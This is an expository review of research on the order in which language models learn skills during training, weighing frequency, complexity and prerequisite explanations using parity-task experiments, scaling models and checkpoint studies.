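# Do language models learn some skills late because those skills depend on earlier ones?

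## Three explanations of why some skills are learned late

Language models learn skills gradually during training. They learn to copy a word early, to put a word in capitals or form its plural somewhat later, then to translate, and later still to do arithmetic in several steps. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 small tasks during the training of models from four openly published families. They found much the same order in all the models, despite differences in size and training text.

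One explanation of this order is that late skills combine earlier ones, so a model cannot learn them, or learns them only slowly, until it has learned the earlier ones. A second is that the training text offers less practice in the late skills. A third is that they are harder in themselves, whatever else the model has learned. A developer who wants a model to learn a late skill sooner should add examples of its component skills if it depends on them, or examples of the skill itself if it is late because it is rare. If the skill is hard in itself, changing the mix of training data may gain little.

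### Training, checkpoints and acquisition times

Language models train on a large body of text, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that does come next, called the target. A target with probability one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a target with probability one hundredth gives a loss of 4.6. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the loss, then repeats the process on the next batch of text, for billions or trillions of tokens. The text mixes Spanish, arithmetic and tax law, with no list of skills to learn, and the model practices a skill only where predicting the next token calls for it.

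Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. A few developers publish theirs, so outsiders can test the model as it was early on.

A skill is a task or a kind of prediction with its own data, on which one can measure a model's performance. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) adds the condition that training on some of that data must improve the model's average performance on the rest. This definition is broad enough to include both writing questions in Spanish about a set of Wikipedia articles and predicting the text of tax court rulings.

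The acquisition time of a skill is the first point in training at which the model's score on it passes a stated threshold. Liu and colleagues used a fixed accuracy threshold and also tried a relative one, set at a fraction of each model's own best score. The agreement between models on the order of skills dropped substantially under the relative threshold, so the regular order is a finding about fixed thresholds. The drop could happen because a model that never gets more than 10% of the answers right reaches four fifths of its best score at 8%, when it can hardly do the task.

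Acquisition times are also coarse. Liu and colleagues used about twenty checkpoints from up to the first trillion tokens of each run, so consecutive measurements are tens of billions of tokens apart. Two skills with the same acquisition time may well have been learned in an order that the checkpoints are too far apart to show. A threshold also records when a score moves, which can be well after the learning began. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) cites earlier work in which progress built up in a network before any score changed.

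A large model usually learns more from each token than a small one, so two models at the same token count can be at quite different stages. Marosi and Antal therefore date skills by background loss, the prediction error on text unrelated to the skill under study, instead of by token count. If two models have the same background loss but only one has the skill, general progress cannot explain the difference. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, dated the learning of single tokens by tracking the loss on each one in its context. For a typical token, the loss stays high for a while, falls within a fairly short stretch of training, and levels off. They took the middle of the fall as the token's learning time.

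### The frequency, complexity and prerequisite accounts

Here $f$ is the share of the training data that exercises a skill, $c$ is the complexity of the function a network must compute to perform the skill, and $T$ is the skill's acquisition time.

On the frequency account, $T$ falls as $f$ rises. Each relevant example adjusts the parameters slightly, and a common skill has more of these examples. Learning a common skill also lowers the total loss by more. Liu and colleagues describe a pure form of this view, the quantization hypothesis, on which a model's abilities come in discrete units that contribute separately to the loss, and the model learns them in whatever order best reduces the total. If two skills are equally complex and neither builds on the other, the frequency account predicts that the model will learn the more common one first, and that it will learn both at the same time if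 a developer makes them equally common.

There is a fair amount of evidence that frequency matters. Wang and colleagues found that models learn rare tokens later than common ones, across the whole range of frequencies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes a similar pattern for facts, which a model learns only after a long plateau whose shape depends on how often different people and things appear in the data.

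On the complexity account, $T$ rises with $c$. The same survey reports that networks first learn low-order statistics, such as how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow others, and fit more intricate structure later. Wang and colleagues measured something close to this by finding, for each token, the shortest stretch of preceding text that recovers 90% of the model's full predictive performance. Tokens that need longer stretches are learned later. The controlled prediction is that, of two equally common and unrelated skills, the model learns the one with the simpler function first, and teaching it one should not help it learn the other.

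The weak point of this explanation is $c$, because there is no agreed way to compute the complexity of a task like translation. Liu and colleagues remark that researchers often leave simplicity underspecified. Without a measure fixed in advance, researchers can end up calling a skill complex because it was learned late, and then no result could count against the explanation.

The prerequisite account holds that a model learns some skills late because they depend on earlier ones. A skill is composite if its task combines simpler tasks, called its components. Liu and colleagues write the expected order as $T_A \le T_B$ for every component $A$ of a composite $B$. Frequency or complexity could also produce this order, but the accounts differ in what they predict when only the model's knowledge of $A$ changes. If the examples of $B$ and their number stay the same, the prerequisite account predicts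 that a model should learn $B$ sooner if it has learned $A$ than if it hasn't. If only frequency or complexity mattered, $T_B$ would not change.

### Strict and helping prerequisites

The idea of a prerequisite skill comes from research on teaching. The American educational psychologist Robert Gagné had studied people learning to construct formulas for the sums of number series, and he suspected that those who struggled lacked skills the course required but did not teach. *Learning Hierarchies* (1968) describes how he looked for these skills. He started from the final task and asked what a person would already have to be able to do to learn it from spoken or written directions alone, then asked the same about each answer. He identified nine lower skills this way, some with no obvious connection to number series, such as finding a numeral in a table from the letters of its row and column.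 He taught seven learners whichever of the nine they lacked, then gave them directions for the final task but no practice. Six of them could do it.

Seven learners is a small sample, and later attempts to confirm such hierarchies had statistical problems. Phillips and Kane (1974), in *On Validating Learning Hierarchies*, found that one test accepted a random order of addition skills as readily as the order they had worked out.

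Gagné used the word "prerequisite" in a stronger and a weaker sense. In a teaching film from Florida State University, Gagné tells course designers to look for skills "the absence of which would make it impossible" to learn the new skill. But in the 1968 article, Gagné says a hierarchy is not the only route to the final task. A learner may skip a step or use a skill from a quite different subject.

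One skill is a strict prerequisite for a second if a language model does not learn the second without it in any practical amount of training. It is a helping prerequisite if the model could still learn the second skill without it, but learning it reduces the data needed. Strict prerequisites are much harder to establish, because a model that hasn't learned the second skill by the end of a training run might still learn it with more training.

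A recent experiment gives a fairly clear case of one skill helping a model learn others. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a small model on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logical derivations, kept the body of the network but discarded its vocabulary of symbols, and then trained it on about 100 billion tokens of web text. It reached 80% average accuracy on 17 language tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the same design needed from a random start. The model without logic also reached 80%, before slipping to 77.3% by the end of the run, so logic was not a strict prerequisite for those tasks. A model first trained on the same amount of sorting and set operations finished at 76.8%, so not every head start helped. The results probably overstate the gain somewhat, because Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one of the models with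 a symbolic head start had reached 80%.

### Using a skill and learning from it

"Depends on" is ambiguous in another way, as an example from Gagné's film shows. To add 47 and 38, a child adds 7 and 8, carries the one, and adds 4, 3 and 1. Performing two-digit addition uses one-digit addition, which is execution dependence. A child who already knows the one-digit sums will also learn the two-digit procedure sooner, because only the carrying and the layout are new. This is learning dependence, where having learned skill $A$ makes skill $B$ learnable sooner.

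Gagné held that lower skills become part of the new skill and, once mastered, make it quick to learn. Often both are true, but either can be true without the other. A quick pupil might start directly on two-digit sums and pick up one-digit addition along the way. The pupil would then use one-digit addition in two-digit sums without having needed to learn it first. Conversely, counting on fingers helps many children learn that 7 and 8 make 15, but a few years later they recall the answer without counting.

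Training on one skill can also help a language model learn another that doesn't require it. When Chen and colleagues trained a model to give single digits of a sum, it learned the ones digit in fewer steps if half of its examples asked for the tens digit, even though working out the ones digit requires nothing from the tens column. The prerequisite account is a claim about learning dependence. Finding a component in a finished model's computation is evidence of execution dependence, but it doesn't show whether the model had to learn that component first or whether the component sped up learning.

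### Why the accounts are hard to separate

Natural Instructions is a large collection of language tasks with written instructions. According to Chen and colleagues, Spanish tasks make up 5% of it and question generation, in which the model writes a question about a given text, makes up 4%. Spanish question generation makes up 0.2%. That is the product of the other two figures,

$$0.05 \times 0.04 = 0.002,$$

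which is what one would get if the language of a task and its type had nothing to do with each other. For every example of the composite there are 25 Spanish examples and 20 of question generation.

Suppose a model learns Spanish first, then question generation, and Spanish question generation last. This order is consistent with the frequency account, because Spanish question generation is at least twenty times rarer than either component skill. It is also consistent with the complexity account, because the model has to get both the language and the form of a question right at once. The prerequisite account predicts exactly this order too, so the observation doesn't favour any of the three accounts over the others.

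In any collection of text counted this way, the composite cannot be more common than either component, because every Spanish question-generation example is also a Spanish example and a question-generation example. Wang and colleagues generalize this by supposing that the patterns of language come in levels, with higher levels combining lower ones. The number of patterns grows with the level $\ell$ as $a^{\ell}$, while the frequency of each one shrinks as $q^{-\ell}$, with $a$ and $q$ both greater than one. (The step from Spanish to Spanish question generation would be one level, with $q$ equal to 25.) They assume that learning time rises with "level or rarity", which leaves open which of the two causes the delay. They also assume that a token becomes easy only once all the patterns it needs have been learned, so dependence is a premise of their model.

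Researchers can remove differences in frequency by generating the training data themselves. Wang and colleagues did this with arithmetic modulo 23, where results wrap around so that every answer is one of 23 numbers. They trained a small network on 51.2 million expressions spread evenly over ten lengths, and it still learned the short expressions first and the long ones last. When they made long expressions much rarer in a second run, the network learned individual test examples in roughly the same order, with a correlation of 0.87 between the two runs. An order can therefore arise even when all lengths are equally common. But a longer expression is a more complex function and also contains shorter expressions, so this experiment cannot separate complexity from dependence. It also does not fully remove differences in frequency, because a single multiplication appears in expressions of every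 length and the model practices it on all of them.

Changing what the model learns alongside the composite skill is more informative. Chen and colleagues compared training on Spanish question generation alone with training on equal parts of Spanish question generation, English question generation, and question answering in both languages, for the same total number of steps. The mixture contained a quarter as many examples of the target skill, yet the model's loss on that skill was 4.1% lower. The gain is small, but if only the frequency of the target skill mattered, the loss should have been higher. The other tasks also exercise Spanish and question writing, and a defender of the frequency account could use this to explain the gain. But that explanation grants that practice on the components can substitute for practice on the composite, which is most of what it means for a prerequisite to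 help.

Researchers have looked for sharper contrasts in toy parity tasks, small networks that learn functions of graded complexity, checkpoints of open language models, and skill graphs, which have an arrow from $A$ to $B$ where training on $A$ helps the learning of $B$. Others have intervened in training. Some removed constructions related to a rare English one ("a beautiful five days") from the training text, and some withheld the targets for one skill in models of chess, molecules and text. Others blocked or supplied an attention mechanism, a part of the network that carries information from one position to another.

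## Parity tasks: independent skills against composite skills

Researchers who design the skills themselves can control how common and complex each one is, and whether it uses another. Several groups have done this with parity tasks. The input is a string of bits (zeros and ones), and the answer is whether the number of ones among certain chosen bits is odd or even. For example, if the chosen bits are the 2nd, 5th and 9th, and their values are 1, 0 and 1, the answer is "even". The other bits are random and don't affect the answer. The network is trained only on strings and their answers, so it has to learn which bits matter. Researchers call the task sparse parity when the chosen bits are a small part of the string.

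### Why sparse parity is hard to learn

There are 635,376 ways to choose 4 bits out of 64, and about $4.9 \times 10^{14}$ ways to choose 16. A large search is manageable if a learner can tell when it is getting closer, but with parity it can't. Suppose the chosen bits are the 2nd, 5th and 9th, and a learner tries the 2nd, 5th and 10th. Its answers are right whenever the 9th and 10th bits are equal, which in random strings is half the time, the same as for a guess with all three bits wrong.

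Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, put this in a formula. They write each bit as $+1$ or $-1$, so that the parity of a set $S$ of bits is the product of those bits, $\chi_S(x)$. For a guessed set $S'$, the average over random strings is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\chi_S(x)\,\chi_{S'}(x)\right] = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S' = S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

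The examples themselves contain plenty of information. Each one rules out about half of the remaining sets, so twenty or so are enough in principle to identify 4 bits out of 64, and about fifty to identify 16. What grows so fast is the work of finding the set. A method that relies on correlations like the one above needs on the order of $n^k$ queries to find $k$ bits out of $n$. (Algebra offers a shortcut. If the answers contain no errors, each example is a linear equation, and one can solve the whole system quickly by Gaussian elimination. Computer scientists believe that even a small rate of wrong answers closes this shortcut.)

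Neural networks do learn the small cases. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on strings of up to $n = 30$ bits, with $k$ between two and four chosen bits. One kind was a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind most language models. With at least one learning rate, every kind solved the task within 100,000 training steps in at least a fifth of the trials. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of $n$, with an exponent proportional to $k$. In most of the networks, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then dropped quickly.

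The networks progressed gradually toward the solution rather than finding it through a lucky blind search. A blind search sometimes succeeds almost at once, but Barak and colleagues saw no such early success in a million trials. They analyzed the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss changes as that parameter changes. At the start of training, the gradient already differs slightly between the weights attached to the relevant bits and the others. Training amplifies this difference step by step, long before the error falls.

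### Independent subtasks at different frequencies

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used parity to build a case where the frequency account should hold exactly. Their task, multitask sparse parity, consists of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network must compute the parity of a particular set of three bits out of the same 100. These 100 bits follow 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on, and the position of that bit specifies the subtask. All the subtasks are equally complex, and the answer to one doesn't help with another. They differ only in how often they come up.

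Let $f_i$ be the share of examples that belong to the $i$th most common subtask. The shares follow a power law,

$$f_i \propto i^{-(\alpha+1)},$$

with $\alpha = 0.4$ in the main runs. That makes the most common subtask about 6,000 times as frequent as the rarest. Each training step used a batch of 20,000 examples, so the most common subtask had nearly 7,000 examples in a typical batch and the rarest had about one.

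To derive an order of learning, Michaud and colleagues assume that the number of steps a subtask needs is inversely proportional to its share. The acquisition times are then

$$T_i \propto \frac{1}{f_i} \propto i^{\alpha+1},$$

and the tenth subtask takes about 25 times as long as the first. Turned around, this relation gives the number of subtasks that the network has learned by step $t$:

$$m(t) = \left(\frac{t}{T_1}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)}.$$

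If every unlearned subtask costs the same extra loss on its own examples, the average loss above its final level $L_\infty$ is proportional to the combined share of the subtasks still unlearned,

$$L(t) - L_\infty \;\propto \sum_{i > m(t)} f_i \;\propto\; m(t)^{-\alpha} \;\propto\; t^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.4$, each doubling of the training time cuts the excess loss by about 18%. The total loss therefore falls smoothly, although each subtask is either learned or not. The model's main purpose was to explain how a neural network's overall loss can improve so predictably while particular abilities appear suddenly.

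The results mostly matched the predictions. The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks. Michaud and colleagues report that the networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The order was less regular when they varied the size of the network instead of the amount of data, possibly because the random starting weights influence which subtasks a small network learns.

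Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, later worked out the full learning curves for a simplified version of the task. Their model already contains the correct function for every skill and only has to learn how strongly to use each one. The strength $R_i$ of skill $i$ is the product of two parameters, $a_i b_i$, which imitates the way signals pass through successive layers of a network. If the two parameters start out equal and the correct strength is 1, gradient descent gives

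$$\frac{dR_i}{dt} = 2\eta f_i\, R_i\,(1 - R_i),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Growth is slow at first because each parameter's gradient is proportional to the other parameter, and both are small. It speeds up as they grow, and slows again near the correct strength. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

$$R_i(t) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1}{R_i(0)} - 1\right)e^{-2\eta f_i t}}.$$

The formula depends on time only through the product $f_i t$. If two skills start at the same strength and one is ten times rarer, the rarer skill's curve is the other's stretched tenfold in time. Skills that start at the same strength are therefore learned in order of frequency, and their acquisition times follow the same power law as before.

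A real network has to find the correct functions first, so Nam and colleagues added one constant for the time this takes. They set this constant using a network trained on a single skill. The formula then predicted fairly well when a network trained on five skills would start to acquire each of them, though the network took longer than predicted to perfect them. In a small transformer, the time at which a skill reached 5% of its full strength also followed the predicted power law.

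The simplicity comes from assuming that skills are independent. The equation for $R_i$ doesn't include any other skill's strength, and Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out complex interactions between skills. So these two studies show that frequency alone can produce a regular order of learning, with sudden jumps, when the skills are equally hard and don't build on one another. We can't tell from them whether the skills in ordinary text meet those conditions.

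Michaud and colleagues also studied ordinary text, using Pythia, a family of openly published language models of different sizes. On some tokens the loss fell at one model size, as it does in the parity task, but on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that predicting most tokens draws on several skills whose benefits add up. The skills are still independent in this account, since each lowers the loss whether or not the model has the others. They also warn that real language models are much more complicated than their parity networks.

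### A composite task with and without its components

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, call this independence one of the main limitations of the earlier model and change the task to remove it. In their version, compositional multitask sparse parity, more than one control bit can be on at once, and the network must give the parity of all the bits that belong to any active subtask.

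The main experiment has four component tasks, each using a separate group of 4 bits out of 64. When all four control bits are on, the answer is the parity of all 16 bits. If the four component answers are odd, even, odd and odd, the total is odd, because three odd numbers and an even one have an odd sum. A network that already has the component answers therefore only needs the parity of four values for the composite task. Without them, it must find the right 16 bits among 64, and there are about 770 million times as many sets of 16 as sets of 4.

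Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark trained networks on equal parts of the five tasks, with 2,000 examples of each at every step. Of 40 networks with different random starting weights, 27 learned the composite task within $2 \times 10^9$ examples, most of them within $2 \times 10^8$. The networks learned the component tasks first. The researchers then trained another 40 networks on the composite task alone, again with 2,000 examples of it per step, and none learned it within $2 \times 10^9$ examples.

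The frequency account predicts the opposite result, because the composite made up only a fifth of the examples in the mixture but all of them in the runs on the composite alone. If the totals count examples of all five tasks, as they appear to, a typical successful network had seen at most 40 million composite examples, while the networks trained only on the composite failed after fifty times as many.

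The components were hardly rare in the runs without the mixture, since the answer to every composite example depends on all four of them. This weakens one possible defence of the frequency account, that the mixture helps by giving extra practice on the components. The other runs lacked examples from which a network could learn one component by itself. A network that has learned three of the four components still does no better than chance on the composite, because the missing one is equally likely to be odd or even, so learning the components one at a time does not reduce the composite's loss.

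Complexity alone also fails to explain the result, because the composite was the same function of the same 16 bits in both sets of runs. It is still part of the explanation. The components matter so much here because learning the composite directly takes so long, and a composite of two 1-bit tasks would hardly need them. The complexity account could work if it measured a function's complexity relative to what the network has already learned, which is close to what leap complexity does. But on that version, learning the components makes the composite simple enough to learn, so the account differs from the prerequisite account mostly in wording.

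The results come about as close as an experiment can to showing that the components are strict prerequisites. A longer run might conceivably have succeeded without them, but the successful networks usually needed only a tenth of the examples allowed. Even with the components in the training mixture, 13 of the 40 networks did not learn the composite.

### How the components help

The networks in this experiment consist of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and passes the total on if it is positive. The networks described so far had two hidden layers, which are the layers between input and output. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark suggest that the first hidden layer computes the four component parities and the second combines them. If so, the network uses the components to compute the composite, which makes this a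 case of execution dependence as well as learning dependence.

A network with a single hidden layer has no second layer in which to combine the component answers, so one would expect it to benefit less. With the same mixture of tasks, 19 of 40 networks with one hidden layer of 128 neurons learned the composite, compared with 27 of 40 networks with two such layers. The shallower networks also had far fewer parameters, about 9,000 against 25,600. When Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark widened the single layer to 361 neurons to make the parameter counts nearly equal, 16 of 40 networks learned the composite. With only 40 runs each, the gap between 27 and 19 could be due to chance. The networks with two hidden layers also learned the composite much faster, and this difference was clearer.

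Still, 19 networks succeeded with only one hidden layer. A footnote in *On the creation of narrow AI* points out that the shallow networks, though slower than the deep ones, did better on the mixture than networks trained on the composite alone. The mixture must therefore help in some way other than by supplying answers for a later layer to combine. (The comparison is probably not quite like with like. The paper counts four configurations of forty runs each for these experiments, which seems to leave none for shallow networks trained only on the composite.)

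The other benefit, which the footnote doesn't describe, may be that the component tasks reveal which 16 of the 64 bits matter. A single hidden layer can compute a parity from the number of ones, without working out the parity of any smaller group, and Barak and colleagues note that $k$ neurons are enough for $k$ bits. A shallow network might therefore use the component tasks to find the right bits and then learn to count the ones among all 16. That would be learning dependence without execution dependence, since the finished network would never compute the four component answers to get the composite one. Nobody has shown that the shallow networks do this, but the possibility is a reason to be cautious about inferring the mechanism from the success rates.

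Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark asked whether developers could train a specialist model on specialist data alone, and their result suggests that this would fail for some tasks. But they call the parity task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear how often real tasks show effects as strong. They point out that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad collection of text. Parity is an extreme case because partial knowledge of the composite task does not improve a model's predictions, whereas in most language tasks it does. A model that knows Spanish but is poor at writing questions will still predict many of the words in a Spanish question, so it can improve at both skills while training only on Spanish questions. In such cases, training on the components as well should help, but it probably would not make the difference between success and complete failure.

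### The Domino effect

In the mixture of parity tasks, the composite skill was learned after its components. That order alone doesn't show that the composite depends on them, even if one skill began to improve just as another reached its limit. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this pattern the Domino effect and found that it can also occur with unrelated skills.

A small network was trained on two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The network made rapid progress on the rarer task only after it had finished learning the common one. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, whereas it would have taken ten times as long if learning time were inversely proportional to frequency.

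Their explanation is the optimizer, the rule that turns a gradient into changes in the parameters. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent, changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Contributions from unrelated skills then add up without interfering, and a skill ten times rarer takes ten times as long to learn. SignGD instead uses only the sign of each number in the gradient and changes every parameter by the same fixed amount. Suppose the common skill contributes $+0.9$ to one parameter's gradient and the rare skill contributes $-0.1$. The total is $+0.8$, so the parameter moves by the full amount in the direction that improves the common skill, and the rare skill's contribution has no effect. Once the network has learned the common skill, that skill's contribution falls to about zero, so the total is $-0.1$ and the parameter moves by the full amount in the other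 direction. The rare skill now improves as fast as the common one did, however rare it is.

Adam, the optimizer used in the parity experiment, falls between stochastic gradient descent and SignGD in how much it delays rarer skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* compares the three in a simplified model with two unrelated skills. With stochastic gradient descent, the rarer skill's delay grows roughly as one over its frequency. With SignGD, the rarer skill never takes more than about twice as long as the common one. With Adam, the delay grows as the skills become more unequal, but more slowly than with stochastic gradient descent.

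The paper condenses this into what it calls the Resource model, in which the skills share a fixed capacity for change. Let $u_i$ be the part of skill $i$ that the network has not yet learned, starting at 1 and falling to 0. Then

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{f_i u_i}{\sum_j f_j u_j + N_0}.$$

Here $\eta$ sets the overall speed, and $N_0$ stands for capacity that benefits no skill, for instance because of random noise in the training steps. The numerator is the size of skill $i$'s gradient, which is large if the skill is common and mostly unlearned. The denominator is the same for every skill, so the speed of each depends on its share of the total. Dividing the equation for one skill by the equation for another gives

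$$u_2 = u_1^{\,f_2/f_1}.$$

If the second skill is ten times rarer than the first, the network has learned about 37% of it by the time it has learned 99% of the first. If the second skill is a hundred times rarer, the network has learned under 5% of it by then, and to an observer it would seem that the network had to learn the first skill before it could learn the second.

In the extreme case, where each skill is far rarer than the one before it and no capacity is wasted, the network learns the skills strictly one after another, and each takes the same time $t_0$. The tenth skill is then complete at $10\,t_0$, compared with 25 times the first skill's acquisition time under the quantization model with $\alpha = 0.4$. The quantization model predicts that the excess loss on multitask sparse parity falls as $t^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$, and the strictly sequential model predicts $t^{-\alpha}$. The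 exponents measured in networks trained with the best Adam settings tended to lie between these two values.

Most language models train with Adam or a similar optimizer, so this is a practical problem for anyone studying published checkpoints. A late skill that starts to improve just as an earlier one levels off may depend on the earlier one, or its gradient may simply have been too small until then. Removing the earlier skill from the training data should distinguish the two explanations. The late skill should appear sooner if the two were only competing for capacity, but later or not at all if it depends on the earlier one. Removing the components from the 16-bit composite's training data delayed or prevented learning, so competition can't account for that case.

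### Replacing a composite with an unrelated task

The experiment with the 16-bit composite compared a mixture of related tasks with the composite alone, so the other tasks might have helped regardless of their content. *Physics of Skill Learning* addresses this with a smaller experiment in which only the composite changes and the rest of the training stays the same.

A network with 50 hidden neurons received strings of 32 bits and had to give three parities for each. Writing $\oplus$ for the parity of two bits, the tasks were

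$$y_1 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_3 \oplus x_4, \qquad y_3 = x_1 \oplus x_2 \oplus x_3 \oplus x_4.$$

The third answer, $y_3$, also equals $y_1 \oplus y_2$, so a network can compute it from the first two. The network began to learn $y_3$ just after it had perfected $y_1$ and $y_2$. This could still have been a Domino effect, without $y_3$ depending on the other two. All three tasks were equally common, but a parity of four bits has a smaller gradient at the start than a parity of two, so the network might have been unable to learn $y_3$ until the other tasks stopped dominating the gradient.

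Liu, Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the third task with the parity of four other bits,

$$y_3' = x_5 \oplus x_6 \oplus x_7 \oplus x_8.$$

This task is as complex and as common as $y_3$, and it competes with the same two tasks. The network learned it much later than $y_3$, most likely because what it had learned for $y_1$ and $y_2$ helped it with $y_3$ in the original version. The paper concludes only that the network must have used the first two tasks "at least in some implicit way", which would cover finding the relevant bits as well as combining the two answers.

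Together with the 27 and 0 successes out of 40, this is strong evidence that prerequisites of this kind exist in small networks. Each experiment covers much of what the other leaves untested, since one removed the components of a fixed composite task, while the other kept the same companion tasks but removed their connection to the target.

### Models that take prerequisites as given

*Physics of Skill Learning* models a known dependency by multiplying the learning rate of a composite skill by a factor that depends on how well the network has learned the components. In one simulation, three skills form a chain in which the third depends on the second and the second on the first. The model learns them in that order, even though the first is the rarest and the third the most common. In another simulation, some skills need only one of two earlier skills. This makes the order looser, so a skill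 descended from all the others is no longer the last to be fully learned.

These simulations start from a dependency graph and calculate learning curves. Researchers studying a language model can measure the learning curves but must infer the graph. The paper calls this inverse problem extremely challenging and doesn't claim to have solved it. Its models also treat each example as belonging to exactly one skill, which is rarely true of a sentence.

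*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) applies a prerequisite rule to language models as a whole. Its theory involves texts, concepts and skills. A language model can learn a concept from a text only if it's the only concept in the text that the model hasn't yet learned. Learning that concept may leave another text with just one unknown concept, so learning continues until no such text remains. The process works like a standard method for recovering missing symbols in a damaged message, so the mathematics of information theory applies.

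Skills come in levels above the concepts. A model acquires a skill at level $l+1$ when it has learned all of that skill's prerequisites at level $l$ and at least one concept linked to the skill. This rule makes advanced skills harder to acquire. If a skill has four prerequisites and the model has a 90% chance of learning each, independently of the others, it has only a 66% chance of learning all four. The chance falls again in the same way at the next level.

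Nayak and Varshney use this model to derive three findings that researchers have reported about large language models. The first is the Chinchilla rule, which says that the most efficient way to use more computing power is to increase the amount of data and the model's size in equal proportion. The second is that the ability to combine skills appears suddenly once enough pairs of skills have occurred together in the training data, because the pairs then link up into one large network. The third is that performance on tasks requiring skills from several levels can plateau and later rise again as models grow.

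These successes provide very little support for the prerequisite account. The derivation of the Chinchilla rule uses only the part of the model that connects texts with concepts, which has no prerequisites, so the rule would follow without them. The explanations of sudden abilities and plateaus do use the levels of skills. However, Nayak and Varshney also assume that advanced skills must occur together more often than basic ones before a model can combine them, reasoning that advanced skills are generally harder to learn. This adds a form of the complexity account to the same part of the model, so an advanced skill could be learned late because of its prerequisites or because of this stricter requirement.

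By assuming that some skills have prerequisites, researchers can show that this is compatible with what they observe and work out what else would follow if it were true. But the assumption isn't evidence that skills in language models have prerequisites, especially since the quantization model produces sudden abilities from independent skills. To distinguish dependent skills from independent ones, a developer would have to train a language model without the texts that teach a prerequisite, but with every example of the advanced skill.

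## Simple functions first, and functions that need intermediate steps

Some of the best evidence for the complexity account in language models concerns the simple statistics of how often words occur and which words follow which.

### Single words, then pairs, then longer sequences

Suppose a model has to predict the last word of "the cat sat on the mat". It could use the unigram probability of "mat", which is how common the word is overall. It could also use the bigram probability, which is how often "mat" follows "the", or the 5-gram probability, which is how often "mat" follows the four words "cat sat on the".

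Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared probabilities like these with the predictions of 1,418 checkpoints from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Most of the models were transformers, and the rest used two other designs, Mamba and RWKV. Some were trained on The Pile and others on OpenWebText, two large collections of text. The test words came from sentences that appear in neither collection.

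All the models went through the same phases. Their predictions first moved toward the unigram probabilities, then away from these and toward the bigram probabilities, and so on up to 5-grams. When the influence of unigram probability peaked, unigram probability, 5-gram probability, and how close a word was in meaning to the words before it together explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. These three measures explained less later, but still at least half, even in the largest models.

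The timing varied. Larger Pythia models generally entered each phase earlier than smaller ones, while the two sizes of GPT-2 showed the opposite pattern. But when Michaelov and colleagues trained a transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model on the same text in the same order, the predictions of all three correlated at 0.93 or higher from the 80th step onward. They suggest that the task of predicting the next word may itself produce these phases, whatever the details of the model. (The Mamba and RWKV models were small and saw only about 2 billion tokens, so we can't be sure that larger ones behave the same way.)

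This is good evidence for the complexity account, partly because the length of a word sequence is a measure of complexity that can be chosen in advance. Frequency could explain the same phases, though, because longer sequences are rarer. Even a program that only counted would need much more text to estimate the frequency of every word pair than of every single word. Comparing two collections of text doesn't remove this difference, because the common words of English are common in both.

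We also can't tell from the phases whether a model has to learn about single words before it can learn about pairs. One could test this by training a model on artificial text in which all words are equally common, which leaves nothing to learn from single words, and checking whether it takes longer to learn the pairs.

### Why training can add one piece at a time

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) offer a theory of why networks might learn simple functions first. They measure a function's complexity by the smallest number of units that a network of a given design needs to compute it. A unit can be a neuron in an ordinary layer or a head, one of several attention mechanisms that work side by side in an attention layer.

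We can picture the loss as the height of a landscape where each point is a setting of the network's parameters. Training moves downhill and slows down where the ground is nearly level. A saddle is a level point from which some directions still lead down. Zhang and colleagues prove that when a narrow network has a level point, a wider network has a corresponding one, where it computes the same function despite its extra units. If more units could reduce the loss, this point is usually a saddle.

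A network that starts with very small weights may therefore get close to the best one-unit solution and stay there for a while, until it starts using a second unit and the loss drops quickly. The same then happens with a third unit. The loss curve has plateaus separated by sudden drops, and the network computes a more complex function after each drop.

For this to work, one piece of the solution has to grow much faster than the rest. Zhang and colleagues find two reasons why it might. In a linear network, whose layers only multiply and add, each pattern linking inputs to outputs initially grows as

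$$e^{s_k t},$$

where $s_k$ is the strength of pattern $k$ in the training data. Suppose one pattern is twice as strong as another and both start at 0.001. When the stronger one reaches 1, the weaker one has only reached about 0.03.

In a simplified attention model, the larger a head is, the faster it grows. The simplest equation of this kind is $dv/dt = v^2$, where $v$ is the head's size. When a head that started at 0.010 reaches 1, one that started at 0.009 is still at about 0.08, so small random differences at the start are enough to separate the heads.

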